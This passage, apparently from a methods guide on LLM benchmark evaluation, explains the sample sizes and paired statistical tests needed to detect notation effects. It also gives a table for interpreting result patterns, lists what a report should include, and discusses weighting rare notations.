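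Very small tests do have a hard limit, which *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) explains. If notation makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Five flips that all go the same way have a probability of 6.25 percent, counting both directions, and six have a probability of about 3 percent. An exact test at the 5 percent level therefore needs at least six flips, and with 60 problems it can't find a gap of less than 10 points significant. GPT-5's loss of two AIME problems out of 30 when Cao and colleagues retold them as stories could never have been significant on its own. (The exact test is also less sensitive than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends other versions that have more power.)

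Researchers can easily miscalculate how many problems they need if they start from a formula for two separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example where scores of 65 and 60 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, require 1,028 problems. Three of the five common formulas and tools that Kotawala checked lead to about 515 if the user adapts their results to paired data in the most obvious way.

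The 470 is also a minimum. Three notations give three pairs to compare, and a strict correction for three tests raises the number to about 630. A model also tends to get problems that share a template right or wrong together, so ten versions of the bus trip with different speeds count as fewer than ten independent problems. Running each problem several times helps when many of the flips are random, as Wang found for comparisons between models, but it can't replace a wider range of problems.

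Showing that a model has no gap needs a different calculation. "No significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance and then testing whether the gap is provably smaller. With 15 percent flips and no real gap, an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points takes about 510 problems, and a margin of 2 points takes about 3,200. (Singh's formula gives about 370 and 2,300. But a researcher has to rule out a gap in each direction, and with those numbers both tests would succeed only 60 percent of the time.)

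### From results to conclusions

The table applies only if the forms are equivalent and the patterns hold over many problems and repeated runs, since a single changed answer is very little evidence.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Fails one form, translates it correctly and solves the translation | The model can use the concept, but doesn't do so reliably in that notation without help |
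| Fails one form, translates it correctly and fails the translation too | The problem is in the calculation, or in how the model carries it out after translating |
| Fails one form, can't translate it, but solves someone else's translation | A reading problem if the translation was clerical, as with digits; a gap in the concept if the translation required it, as from story to equation |
| Solves every form but can't translate between them | Useful skill in each form, but no good evidence of one concept behind them |
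| Solves the familiar forms and fails a new notation despite clear rules | Skill in familiar notations; the failure may come from learning the rules or from the concept |
| Flips no more often than under a paraphrase | Sensitivity to wording, with no sign of an effect of notation |
| Fails every form | Nothing about notation; the model may lack the concept or be unable to do the calculation |
| Gives the same wrong answer in every form | A consistent mistake, or an error in the answer key |
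| Refuses, breaks off or ignores the answer format | Nothing about the concept |
| Solves every form, learns a new notation and translates in both directions | The strongest evidence that answers alone can give for having the concept |

The row about the new notation is ambiguous because the model may not know the symbols. If a model adds correctly in ordinary digits but not in invented symbols, the test should also include questions about the symbols themselves, such as which comes after Y. If the model gets those wrong, its failure to add is little evidence about whether it understands addition.

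Even the pattern in the last row doesn't rule out memorized answers, because a model may have seen the same problems in several forms. Generating new problems from the specifications reduces that risk.

### What to report besides the average

A benchmark report should include accuracy for each form, joint accuracy, and the number of flips in each direction, alongside the flip rates for reruns and paraphrases. Similar averages can hide many changed answers. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and found average accuracies 0.58 points apart, although 17.7 percent of the answers were right in one version and wrong in the other. In a larger collection of published results, 145 comparisons had identical scores, but in 128 of them the models got different problems right.

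It also helps to report the share of problems that get the same wrong answer in every form. In Atta-Duncan's test of number formats, this was at most 0.3 percent after corrected grading, so almost all the remaining mistakes depended on how the problem was written. A much higher share would suggest a general weakness in the model or errors in the answer key.

Readers also need the counts of refusals and unfinished answers, the tokens used for each form, and the translation scores. The individual answers would be most useful, because anyone could then recalculate the rest. Current practice is far from this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with individual answers for the tasks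 in question.

### Whether rare notations should count less

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to add numbers in invented symbols, so such problems shouldn't lower a score meant to measure everyday usefulness. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of problems in ordinary digits and 30 percent in a rare script. If one user in a hundred writes in that script, the model solves 89.4 percent of what people ask. On a benchmark that weights the two notations equally, it would score 60 percent. Any average depends on how its parts are weighted. Sühr and colleagues mention that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average rewards knowledge of law far more.

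But frequency in training text is a poor guide to what users need. Someone who works with Thai government documents may see Thai digits every day, although they are rare in training text. Unfamiliar notations can also be common as a group even if each one is rare. A company's spreadsheets may have column names and abbreviations that appear nowhere else, and engineers make up symbols for a single report. An average score over popular notations would be a poor measure of how well a model handles the notations these users work with.

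Success in a rare notation is also better evidence that a model understands the concept than success in a common one, even if nobody uses the rare notation again. If each notation is scored separately, a company choosing a model can weight the scores by how often its users write each notation, and a researcher studying addition can examine the rare notations separately.
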